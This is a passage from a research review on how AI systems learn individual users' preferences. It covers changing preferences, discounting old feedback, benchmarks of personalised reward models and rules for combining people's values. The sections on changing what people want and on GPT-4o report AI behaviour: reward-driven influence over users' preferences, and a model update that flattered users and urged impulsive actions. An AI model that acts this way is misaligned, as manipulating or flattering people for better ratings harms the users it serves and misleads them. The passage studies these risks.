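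A larger study could test this by randomly varying the suggestions. Half the participants might see a suggestion about garbage and the other half one about taking apples, with everyone labelling the same cases before and after. If each group came to care much more about the criterion it had seen, the dialogue would be shaping people's definitions, not just helping people express them. The researchers could then show each group the other suggestion. If someone kept their definition after considering both, there would be more reason to treat it as their own.

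Checking whether people give the same labels a week after a dialogue would help to show whether their views had settled. It would not be enough to show that they would have reached the same views without the system's influence. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices of faces, and people later favoured the faces they had not originally chosen. In others, secretly reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

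### Small samples and older models

All 30 participants came from the University of Waterloo, and their average age was 24 in the study of respect and 26 in the driving study. They may have been unusually comfortable explaining abstract criteria in writing. People who find this difficult could gain more from the model's guesses, or be more inclined to accept them. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to a wider population or to other values.

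According to the 2025 paper, the system used GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, but according to the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo produced the guesses and suggestions. A current model would probably apply a user's stated criteria more accurately and might need fewer explanations. Its suggestions might also be more persuasive, so better accuracy alone would not show that it had influenced people less.

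Larger and newer studies have examined parts of the process. Schroeder and colleagues tested labels suggested by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently people rate. Neither study tested a full reflective dialogue, so the evidence comparing such dialogues with quick labels still comes from the 30 people in Waterloo.

The Waterloo researchers also only predicted labels and did not train an agent with the resulting rewards. Training can require millions of steps, and running a language model on every episode could take too much compute. Blair and colleagues suggest having the model write the user's criteria as a computer program, which would use much less compute but be less flexible.

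## Preferences and concepts that change over time

Most of the methods described so far treat everything a person has said or chosen as evidence about the same preferences, however long ago it was. Suppose Amir had come back to the chatbot in June, five months after he picked the short mortgage answer, and had picked the longer of two similar answers. Noise could explain the difference, but so could four kinds of change:

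| What changed | Amir's situation in June | What to do with his January vote |
|---|---|---|
| The context | He is reading on a laptop instead of a phone | Keep it, as evidence about reading on a phone |
| His taste | He has bought a house and now wants the details | Give it less weight, or drop it |
| His concept | He still votes for the "clearer" answer, but has decided that a table can make an answer clearer | Ask him to judge the January pair again |
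| The system's influence | Months of long answers from the chatbot have accustomed him to them | Decide whether June's Amir should overrule January's |

The developer can't distinguish these cases from two votes. Asking Amir the June question again the same day would measure the noise in his votes, but he would probably pick the long answer again in all four cases. The developer would need other evidence, such as a vote Amir casts on his phone in June, Amir's reasons for the new choice, or the votes of similar users who had not been getting long answers.

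### How often preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) had 160 people rate 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, in seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Of the 470 events that went ahead and had full ratings, 17.5% were followed by changes of at least three points in between two and five of the six ratings. The share was 45.7% when changes of at least two points were counted.

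Some of this change is probably noise. If random error gave each rating a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about a fifth of events would meet the three-point test without any real change. The estimate excludes events that participants delayed or cancelled. Repeating the calculation for those events would help show how much ratings change even when an event doesn't go ahead as planned. The sample was also unusual, since 87% of participants reported working in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

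### How many old judgements to keep

Suppose a developer wants to know Amir's current chance of preferring a short answer, and estimates it from the share of short answers among his last n choices. If each choice has a noise variance of s², averaging n of them leaves a squared error of s²/n. If his preference also drifts steadily by d per choice, the choices are about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind by about dn/2. The total squared error is roughly

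s²/n + (dn/2)².

A larger n reduces the noise but increases the lag. The total is smallest where its derivative, −s²/n² + d²n/2, equals zero, so the best n is the cube root of 2s²/d². A choice between two options has a variance of at most 0.25. With s² = 0.25, the best n is about 17 if Amir's preference drifts by one percentage point per choice (d = 0.01), and about 6 if it drifts by five. At the slower rate, the typical error is 0.15 with 17 choices and 0.26 with 50, so including the 33 older choices makes the estimate less accurate.

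These numbers are only illustrative, because they assume steady drift in one direction at a known rate. But the formula does show why drift is especially damaging when feedback is sparse. If Amir's preference drifts by two points a month and he votes ten times a month, d is 0.002, the best window is his last 50 votes, and the typical error is 0.09. If he votes twice a year, d is 0.12, the best window is his last three votes, which span a year, and the typical error is 0.34, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

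Feedback from other users can help if those users are changing in the same way. For example, Chatbot Arena voters became stricter over time on average. A developer could estimate such a trend from everyone's votes and adjust each person's old votes to account for it. This would not help with changes particular to Amir.

### Discounting old comparisons

A window drops each judgement once it reaches a certain age. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces each judgement's weight gradually. Its method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's penalty by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight after about 14 time steps. In the illustration above, given a long history, discounting by γ has the same error as a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) choices. A window of 17 corresponds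 to a γ of 0.89, and a window of 6 to a γ of 0.71.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, with simulated drift. In one test, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain date and from another afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary DPO mainly learned the old preferences, and discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20%. In another test, preferences moved gradually from US survey answers to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend for itself, made little difference. When preferences stayed the same, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO.

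Son and colleagues also bound how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. They divide the error into a learning term and a tracking term, which correspond to the noise and the lag in the formula above. For a fixed total drift, their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while the usual rate for stable preferences is n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times.

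In one test, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. They also trained a single model on 10,000 or more comparisons, so discounting still left plenty of recent data. It would leave very little data from someone who has voted only three times. Discounting by age also assumes that all preferences go out of date at the same rate. Amir's liking for short answers may last a few months, but Dina, who avoids paying interest for religious reasons, may avoid it all her life. A year-old choice that revealed her preference should keep its full weight.

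### Updating a stored profile

An assistant that keeps a written profile could in principle replace one outdated entry without changing the rest. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) includes a basic test of this, in which an answer must state the new value after the old one changes. Li and colleagues built a harder test, HorizonBench, in which a user mentions a life event without saying how it has changed their preferences. Later conversations sometimes reveal the new preference.

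The researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, with an average of about 4,300 turns per user. One user, a restaurant owner, at first likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire and an award, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a "confidence jolt" the night before a debate, the model must choose among five replies. One sets out three steps, and another tells a story, as she used to prefer.

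The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the test includes only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. When a preference had changed, 29.2% of the wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

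All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was small (25.1% versus 27.9%), so most of the difficulty came from something other than the changes.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a sample of 200 questions. Given only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Astra's accuracy by 22 percentage points and Argon's by 11.

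Replacing the full history with a keyword search for passages that resemble the question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. A conversation about a life event, such as a new job or an illness, may never mention how the user likes to receive advice, so a search for that preference can miss it. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. The two newer models also did worse when they took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from the notes, even though they were told to record any changes.

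The rules for editing a profile can make outdated entries last longer. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models are instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicts them. The paper says deployed memory systems similarly favour keeping information, and acknowledges that the rule itself encourages profiles to grow. A user who mentions a new job doesn't directly contradict an entry about their old preferences, so the entry would stay.

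Updating a user's profile more often may not be enough to keep up with changing preferences. In *LikeBench* (2025), models updated a short summary of the user after every turn. This raised GPT-5's likability score from 3.939 to 4.055 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.828 to 3.914, but did not help the other models. The simulated users' preferences never changed, so the test shows only whether frequent updates help a model learn fixed preferences.

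An assistant can also be too quick to assume that a user's preferences have changed. Li and colleagues showed three people a user's old preference and the user's side of a conversation about a life event, then asked them to pick the new preference from five options. Across 60 cases, the majority picked the intended preference 87% of the time, but the researchers had designed these events to change preferences. Among real people, fewer than one in five events met the researchers' test for a change. An assistant that assumes every new chief executive wants blunt advice is stereotyping, and it could ask the user instead.

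In *Beyond Static Dialogues* (2026), the preferences in a simulated profile change 0.3 times a day on average, or about twice a week. If real people's preferences change less often, a model trained on such simulated users might revise real people's profiles too often.

### Concepts that people refine while labelling

People who sort examples into categories often discover partway through that they need to revise their definition. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. It makes labels inconsistent, because the early ones follow a different definition from the later ones.

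Experts' concepts can change over time too. *Better machine learning through data*, a set of slides, describes a study in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. For six of the nine, a statistical test indicated that the changes were more than random slips. If a person's definition stays the same, about as many labels should change from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". If 37 of someone's 200 labels changed, 28 from "yes" to "no" and nine the other way, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 200 times. The test can miss people who swap one criterion for another, because their labels may change equally in both directions.

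Ordinary labelling tools offer a fixed set of categories and give people little help in revising earlier decisions. With structured labelling, people also sort examples into groups within each category and tag the groups. Someone looking for hateful posts might put those with reclaimed slurs in a separate group under "hateful". If they later decide these posts aren't hateful, they can move the whole group at once. In a series of five experiments, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with this approach than with ordinary labelling. Their final definitions weren't necessarily better, since people can apply a poor definition consistently.

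Discounting would handle a revised definition badly because it would reduce the weight of all the early labels, including those that are still correct under the new definition. Moving a group corrects only the labels that need it. It also leaves the decision to the labeller, whereas in a reflective dialogue the system's own suggestions may have prompted the new definition.

### When a system gains by changing what people want

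A system rewarded for satisfying people can get more reward by giving them what they want or by making them want things that are easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores −100 by his original preferences, but it also makes him a believer, so each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories gives the same total reward after two steps and a higher total after three. A system can learn to do this without any intent to manipulate, because training reinforces whatever behaviour leads to more reward.

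Shortening the system's planning horizon would remove the incentive in Bob's case, but it can create others. Clickbait gets more attention at first and then erodes people's trust, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will show it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon rules out every incentive to influence people.

The underlying problem is to decide which version of a person should judge the system. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules:

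| Who judges the system's actions | Argument for | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores everything they objected to along the way |
| The person at the start | The system should gain nothing by changing their preferences | Holds them to views they may outgrow, and can still lead to influence |
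| The person they would have become without the system | Allows them to change naturally | Gives up on helping them to improve further, and can still lead to influence |
| The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Rules out influence | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, considering only the next step | The system cannot plan to change them | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
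| One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | Uses the judgement considered most reliable | Somebody must choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Harms no version of the person | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging by a person's initial preferences is not always safe, as the paper's example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to dislike being a poet. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there, even though he is unhappy at every later step.

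In Bob's case, the strictest rule, which protects every version of the person, allows only inaction. That may seem right for conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could apply to a demanding course that Bob dreads at first and later values, and the rule would forbid that too. Carroll and colleagues argue that nobody can decide which influence is legitimate by mathematics alone, so somebody has to make an ethical judgement.

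Discounting old comparisons also favours one version of the person, the most recent, whatever caused the change. If a system had converted Bob, discounting would gradually erase the evidence that he once objected. Son and colleagues say their method treats present preferences as the most important.

The examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people's preferences. They also assume that the developer knows what every version of the person would want, which is more than sparse feedback could reveal. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumption strengthens their argument, since choosing between versions is still difficult even with that knowledge.

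### What short-term ratings rewarded in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

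The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of users sometimes made the problem worse. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

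Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on whether people liked the answers, so flattery that earns a thumbs-up would probably also do well in the trial. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and said it was adding one.

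The episode shows that ratings of single answers can reward a model for pleasing people in ways that may not serve them. Users rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already had its effect. Carroll and colleagues raise this concern about RLHF in general, because a model may learn to win over the person who judges it. The episode does not show that the model changed what anyone wanted, and OpenAI could not say how much each part of the update had contributed.

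## How well the methods predict real people

Most studies test these methods by hiding some of a person's choices, fitting the model to the rest and counting how many hidden choices it predicts. Guessing gets half of them right. A pooled reward model does better without knowing anything about the person, because people agree on many pairs of answers, so personalised methods should be compared with the pooled model. They often beat it by four percentage points or more on simulated users, but usually by zero to three points on real people's choices.

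### Who is in the test sets

PRISM covers the widest range of people. In 2023, 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, averaging just over five conversations each (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Participants wrote their own prompts, rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. Two ratings of answers to the same prompt give one comparison. The models were instructed to keep answers under 50 words, so PRISM can reveal little about people who disagree about length, as Amir and Beth do.

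In the Reddit TLDR dataset, annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. After removing people with too few labels, Cai and colleagues had 40 annotators with about 3,750 pairs each, compared with 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each. Researchers can therefore use Reddit TLDR to measure accuracy for one person quite precisely, but data from 40 people doing one task provide little evidence of how much other people vary.

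Other researchers have looked for people who gave more feedback on a wider range of subjects. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. They kept English-language data from 200 people who each had at least 50 usable comparisons, with a median of 225 per person. The 38 Chatbot Arena users whom Xu and colleagues studied each had at least 25 comparisons for training. Few people give that much feedback, so these users may not be typical.

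Simulated users can supply any number of labels. UltraFeedback-P uses chatbot answers scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated group prefers the answer that scores higher on one particular quality. In PersonalLLM, each user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models. Xu and colleagues built users in a similar way from HelpSteer2, in which people rated answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity.

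Some recent benchmarks give the model a written description of the user. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) tests whether a model picks the answer that suits a given persona, and compares results with and without the persona. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains reward models on Chatbot Arena comparisons and tests them on separate questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Both measure how well a model uses a profile it is given, which is an easier task than inferring one from a few votes.

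### Comparing methods on the same people

Cai and colleagues compared most of the main approaches on real people's choices. They trained each method on half the people in a dataset, then adapted it to each of the others using some of that person's choices. The table shows the percentage of hidden choices each method predicted, averaged over 20 random splits. "Known" users were in the training half. On Reddit TLDR, each known user supplied 100 labels and each new user 50.

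| Method | PRISM, known | PRISM, new | Reddit, known | Reddit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Pooled model trained on these data | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| PAL (prototypes) | 61.7 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| LoRe (shared features, personal weights) | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Variational preference learning (encoder) | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
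| GPO (past choices as an input) | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Induced personas, prompting only | 63.9 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| Induced personas, fine-tuned model | 64.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

For new users, training on everyone's pooled choices raised accuracy by 4.7 points on PRISM and 5.2 on Reddit TLDR. The best personalised method added another 0.7 and 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from learning what these raters liked on average. Every method also did about as well for new users as for known ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the methods extract little information about individuals from so few labels, rather than because they adapt well.

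The ranking of the methods differs between studies. On PRISM, variational preference learning beat PAL by 2.6 points for new users in this comparison, but PAL won by 2.0 points when Lee and colleagues tested them with a different language model. LoRe's results are more consistent. In both studies, it did worse than the pooled model for new users on PRISM and better on Reddit TLDR, where each person supplied more labels.

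Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce LoRe's published accuracies but got lower ones, and LoRe's developers told them that a data-processing bug had affected the published figures. Cai and colleagues followed the LoRe study in choosing their datasets, and it is unclear whether the bug affected their results too.

### Why simulated users make personalisation look better

This table shows the gain over a pooled model for new users:

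| Test set | Study | Pooled model | Best personalised method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users (simulated) | Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 95.1 | 4.6 |
| PersonalLLM, least varied users (simulated) | Lee and colleagues | 94.6 | 96.4 | 1.8 |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated) | Xu and colleagues | 63.2 | 71.2 | 8.0 |
| PRISM (real) | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 64.9 | 0.7 |
| PRISM (real) | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
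| Reddit TLDR (real) | Cai and colleagues | 67.8 | 69.0 | 1.2 |
| Reddit TLDR (real) | Xu and colleagues | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (real) | Xu and colleagues | 78.1 | 81.0 | 2.9 |

Lee and colleagues give the clearest contrast because they tested the same methods on simulated and real users. Personalisation removed almost half of the pooled model's errors for the most varied simulated users, but fewer than one in 25 for the real users in PRISM.

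The gain of 5.8 points on Reddit TLDR is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' pooled model scored slightly below an off-the-shelf reward model, and its accuracy varied by about four points between runs. Cai and colleagues' pooled model scored 67.8% with the same numbers of annotators and labels, and using it as the baseline would reduce the gain to 2.3 points. On HelpSteer2, the off-the-shelf model scored 67.4%, and using that as the baseline would reduce the gain from 8.0 points to 3.8. The 38 Chatbot Arena users had only 571 test comparisons between them, so a gain of 2.9 points for half of those users is about eight more correct predictions.

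Simulated users are easier to predict partly because they choose consistently. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, a user always picks the answer with the higher score, so a perfect model would be right every time. Each user also adds up 13 likes and dislikes, which matches the reward-feature model's assumption that choices depend on a sum of weighted features. Similarly, PersonalLLM users are mixtures of reward models, and several of the methods tested on them describe each user as a mixture of learned reward functions. Nobody knows whether Amir's preferences add up in this way.

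Researchers can also choose how much simulated people disagree. In Barreto and colleagues' most varied population, each feature has a 50% chance of being one that a user likes. Every possible user then has an equally likely opposite, who would make the opposite choice on every pair. The votes split evenly, so no pooled model can beat chance, and even slightly effective personalisation looks impressive by comparison.

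With real people, a pooled model may already personalise a little. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. If people who ask about poetry mostly like warm answers and people who ask about tax mostly like terse ones, a pooled model can learn both patterns without knowing who is asking.

### A direct test of the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues built a model that gives everyone the same population weights and adds a personal adjustment for each user. Setting all the adjustments to zero shows how much they contribute.

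On Community Alignment, removing the per-person adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The population weights alone beat an off-the-shelf reward model by about three points, even for people whose choices the model had never seen. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a model fitted to someone else, chosen at random, predicted a person's choices about as well as their own model did. The adjustments were no more useful for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

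The researchers then checked that their method could find personal preferences where they existed. They simulated 60 people who disagreed on 37% of pairs. One set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, and personal weights predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough labels per person to reveal a strong preference like the planted one.

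The method could still miss preferences that are weak or that its features do not capture. It takes its features from a reward model trained on pooled judgements and keeps them fixed, so they may leave out what users disagree about. Lee and colleagues instead trained the language model's features together with the users' weights, and found a gain of 1.4 points on PRISM.

### How many labels help

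Accuracy on simulated users rises more slowly after the first few labels. On UltraFeedback-P, Choi and colleagues found that eight labels were enough to place a new user well, while Barreto and colleagues' more complicated users needed about 30. On HelpSteer2, increasing a new user's labels from 10 to 50 raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' PerSPL method only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

The results for real people conflict. Cai and colleagues found that every method they varied improved steadily as new users supplied more examples, although LoRe needed more than the others before it gained much. Eldagla and colleagues tried 5, 10, 25 and 50 comparisons from each new user and found that adapting to the user never beat the population weights. With five comparisons, adapting lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the adjustment fitted noise, and the loss shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

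Additional labels help little once each known annotator has provided many. On Reddit TLDR, raising the number of labels per known annotator from 100 to 150 improved the pooled model, Meta Reward Modeling and PerSPL by 0.3 points or less. For Amir, who has voted three times, a developer would do well to start from the pooled prediction and adjust it gradually.

### The highest accuracy a model could reach

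A model cannot predict every choice of someone who contradicts themselves. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people preferred the same answer 68% of the time, but a model could be right more often than that, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. Ignoring ties, people would repeat themselves 68% of the time if they picked their favourite 80% of the time on every pair, and a model that knew every favourite would then be right 80% of the time. They would also repeat themselves 68% of the time if they were certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, but then no model could be right more than 68% of the time.

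With that level of consistency, the highest possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. If PRISM users are similar, the best methods, at about 65%, may have room to improve by about 3 to 15 percentage points. The limit also depends on which pairs people judge. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL reached 81% for new users after the researchers removed ties, which are often the hardest cases to predict.

### What accuracy for one person can show

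A few test comparisons cannot show how well a method serves one person. If a model is right 65% of the time and the person has 20 test comparisons, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/20), or about 11 percentage points. The model could serve two people equally well and still score 55% for one and 75% for the other. In the split of PRISM that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median user had 15 test comparisons. The average over all 15,754 comparisons is much more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Reddit TLDR has almost 1,900 test comparisons per annotator, which reduces the standard error for one person to about one point.

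This makes results for the worst-served users hard to interpret. With ten test comparisons per person, luck could explain Meta Reward Modeling's average accuracy of 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, 43.9% for the lowest fifth, and 53.2% for the lowest half. If each person had 15 comparisons, luck would bring the lowest tenth down only to about 43%, so a result of 37.9% would mean that some people really were getting worse predictions. To identify them, a developer would need to test each person on hundreds of choices, or find a group whose members share the problem and average over them.

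Tests can also be too easy if their questions come from a small pool. Choi and colleagues raise this concern about the original version of UltraFeedback-P. The method inferred users' preferences from a small, fixed set of pairs, and the test used the same set. A model can then learn how each group feels about each answer without learning what makes an answer appealing. This can matter a lot, as their own graph network was far more accurate on answers it had already seen than their reward model was on new ones.

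### Do better predictions lead to better answers?

A model that predicts choices well may still not help a chatbot write answers that people prefer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Kirk and colleagues did, by inviting PRISM participants back two years later. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, each talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which:

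- Llama 3.1 8B without further training
- the same model trained with DPO on all PRISM participants' choices
- a personalised version, which also learned a vector for each participant from that person's own choices
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt, based on either their demographic details or a profile that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations

Participants talked with chatbots about four themes, including emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. They spent at least two minutes on each theme, then ranked and rated the chatbots.

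People preferred both fine-tuned models to the original model and to the prompted one, even though the prompts used 38 times as many tokens. But the personalised version had only a marginal advantage over the one trained on everyone's choices. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on choices from a diverse population, which matches the results from predicting choices. It also made little difference whether the prompt contained demographic details or a full profile.

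The study may understate what personalisation can do. The personal vectors came from judgements made two years earlier, and any change in people's preferences since then would hurt the personalised model more than the pooled one. The researchers also tested only one way of learning the vectors. On the other hand, fine-tuning made the chatbots wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short conversation, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits may do harm over time.

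The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in much the same order as the real people. But GPT-4o predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users also talked about different topics, resembled one another more than the participants did, and were more influenced by where each chatbot appeared on the screen. Such simulations may help a developer choose between methods, but they are a poor check on whether a method has learned what Amir wants.

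## Combining the values learned from individuals into one decision

Some decisions must be the same for everyone, even if a model predicts each person's choices well. A website can show Amir a short explanation and Beth a long one, but it must either remove a comment for everyone or leave it up. Shirali and colleagues give two more reasons to train one chatbot for everybody. The developer may not know who is asking, and a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety sometimes matters more than each user's preferences.

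The developer then needs a rule for combining preferences, and sensible rules can disagree even when the developer knows everyone's rewards exactly. In the earlier example with summaries, three equally large groups gave short, medium and long summaries rewards of (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0):

| Rule | What the chatbot writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Short or long | Both average 1.33, and medium averages 1 |
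| Best for the worst-off group | Medium | Every group gets 1, while short or long leaves some group with 0 |
| A panel with half its seats for the first group and a quarter for each of the others | Long | Its average over the seats is 2, and the others average 1 |
| One reward function per group, used in turn | Each length a third of the time | Each group gets its favourite a third of the time |

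An and Du note that results such as Arrow's theorem show that many desirable properties of rules for combining individual values are incompatible, so no rule is best in every respect. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule more a social and policy question than a technical one.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes that rater's choices most probable. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During chatbot training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the chatbot to raise it.

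GPT-4 simulated the raters in the main tests. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a pooled reward model predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices but only 42.0% of the smaller group's, worse than guessing. A chatbot trained with this reward model beat the original chatbot 55.1% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45.1% by the smaller group's. With the method that prioritizes the worst-off group, those win rates were 57.5% and 60.0%.

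That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers describe training its reward models on two groups of equal size. A pooled model trained on equal groups scored 56.0% and 52.0%. Across three such pairs of groups, the worst-off method's lead over equal pooling ranged from 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain most of these leads.

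### Scores without a common zero

The worst-off rule needs to know how well off different people are, which, as noted earlier, comparisons do not reveal. Suppose a bank wants to print one explanation of mortgages. Amir scores the long version 0 and the short one 1, while Beth scores them 2 and 0. Adding 5 to both of Amir's scores, or to both of Beth's, leaves every choice probability unchanged, so all three rows of this table fit the same choices:

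| Scores | Long (Amir, Beth) | Short (Amir, Beth) | Worst-off rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | Tie | Long, 1 to 0.5 |
| 5 added to Amir's | 5, 2 | 6, 0 | Long, 2 to 0 | Long, 3.5 to 3 |
| 5 added to Beth's | 0, 7 | 1, 5 | Short, 1 to 0 | Long, 3.5 to 3 |

The worst-off rule reverses its decision, but the average is higher for the long version every time, by the same margin. Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's scores together, also fails, because the long version wins 10 to 0 in the second row but the short version wins 5 to 0 in the third.

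Shirali and colleagues prove that this happens to every rule except weighted sums. They consider rules that compute an answer's group score from people's scores for that answer alone. If the ranking must survive adding any constant to any person's scores, then the difference between two answers' group scores can depend only on how much each person's score changes from one answer to the other. It follows that the effect of two changes together must equal the sum of their separate effects. Among functions without wild jumps, only weighted sums have this property. (A rule such as the cube of a weighted sum also survives, but it ranks answers in the same order.)

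The proof does not cover rules that also depend on other answers, such as the Borda score, which uses only the chances of winning comparisons. A developer could also make the worst-off rule work by measuring each person's gain over a fixed alternative, such as the bank's current leaflet. But the leaflet then affects the decision. If Amir scores it 0 and Beth scores it −3, the long version gives them gains of 0 and 5, and the short one gives gains of 1 and 3. The rule picks the short version, although Beth prefers the long one, because the current leaflet suits her so badly that either version is a big improvement.

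Someone who cares about the worst-off can reply that the proof is a reason to collect other data. The bank could test whether each reader can work out a monthly repayment after reading each version. If Amir fails with the long version and Beth succeeds with both, that is evidence about who needs help. Ratings on a scale with labelled ends also provide some information about levels, though people use such scales differently, and the repeated ratings in PRISM showed that people don't always use them consistently.

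Weighted sums can also take some account of fairness. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, though the right weights cannot be determined from comparisons.

### How errors about individuals affect the group

With sparse feedback, the developer has only rough estimates of each person's scores. Suppose ten people's estimated scores for an answer have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s. The errors mostly cancel in the average, whose error has a standard deviation of s/√10, or about 0.32s. The minimum, however, tends to be an estimate that is too low. If all ten people truly have the same score, the lowest estimate will be about 1.5s too low on average. With 100 people, it will be about 2.5s too low.

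The worst-off rule penalises answers that the developer knows less about, because its bias is larger for them. A bias that was equal for every answer would not change the ranking on average. If ten people like two answers equally, but the typical error in estimating each person's rating is 0.2 for a familiar answer and 1 for an unusual one, the rule will rate the unusual answer about 1.2 lower on average.

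The rule also tends to pick the wrong person to protect. Suppose the estimate for Amir, who has voted three times, has a standard error of 1, while the estimates for nine frequent voters have standard errors of 0.2. If all ten people are equally well off, Amir will look worst off about 38% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if the errors were equal.

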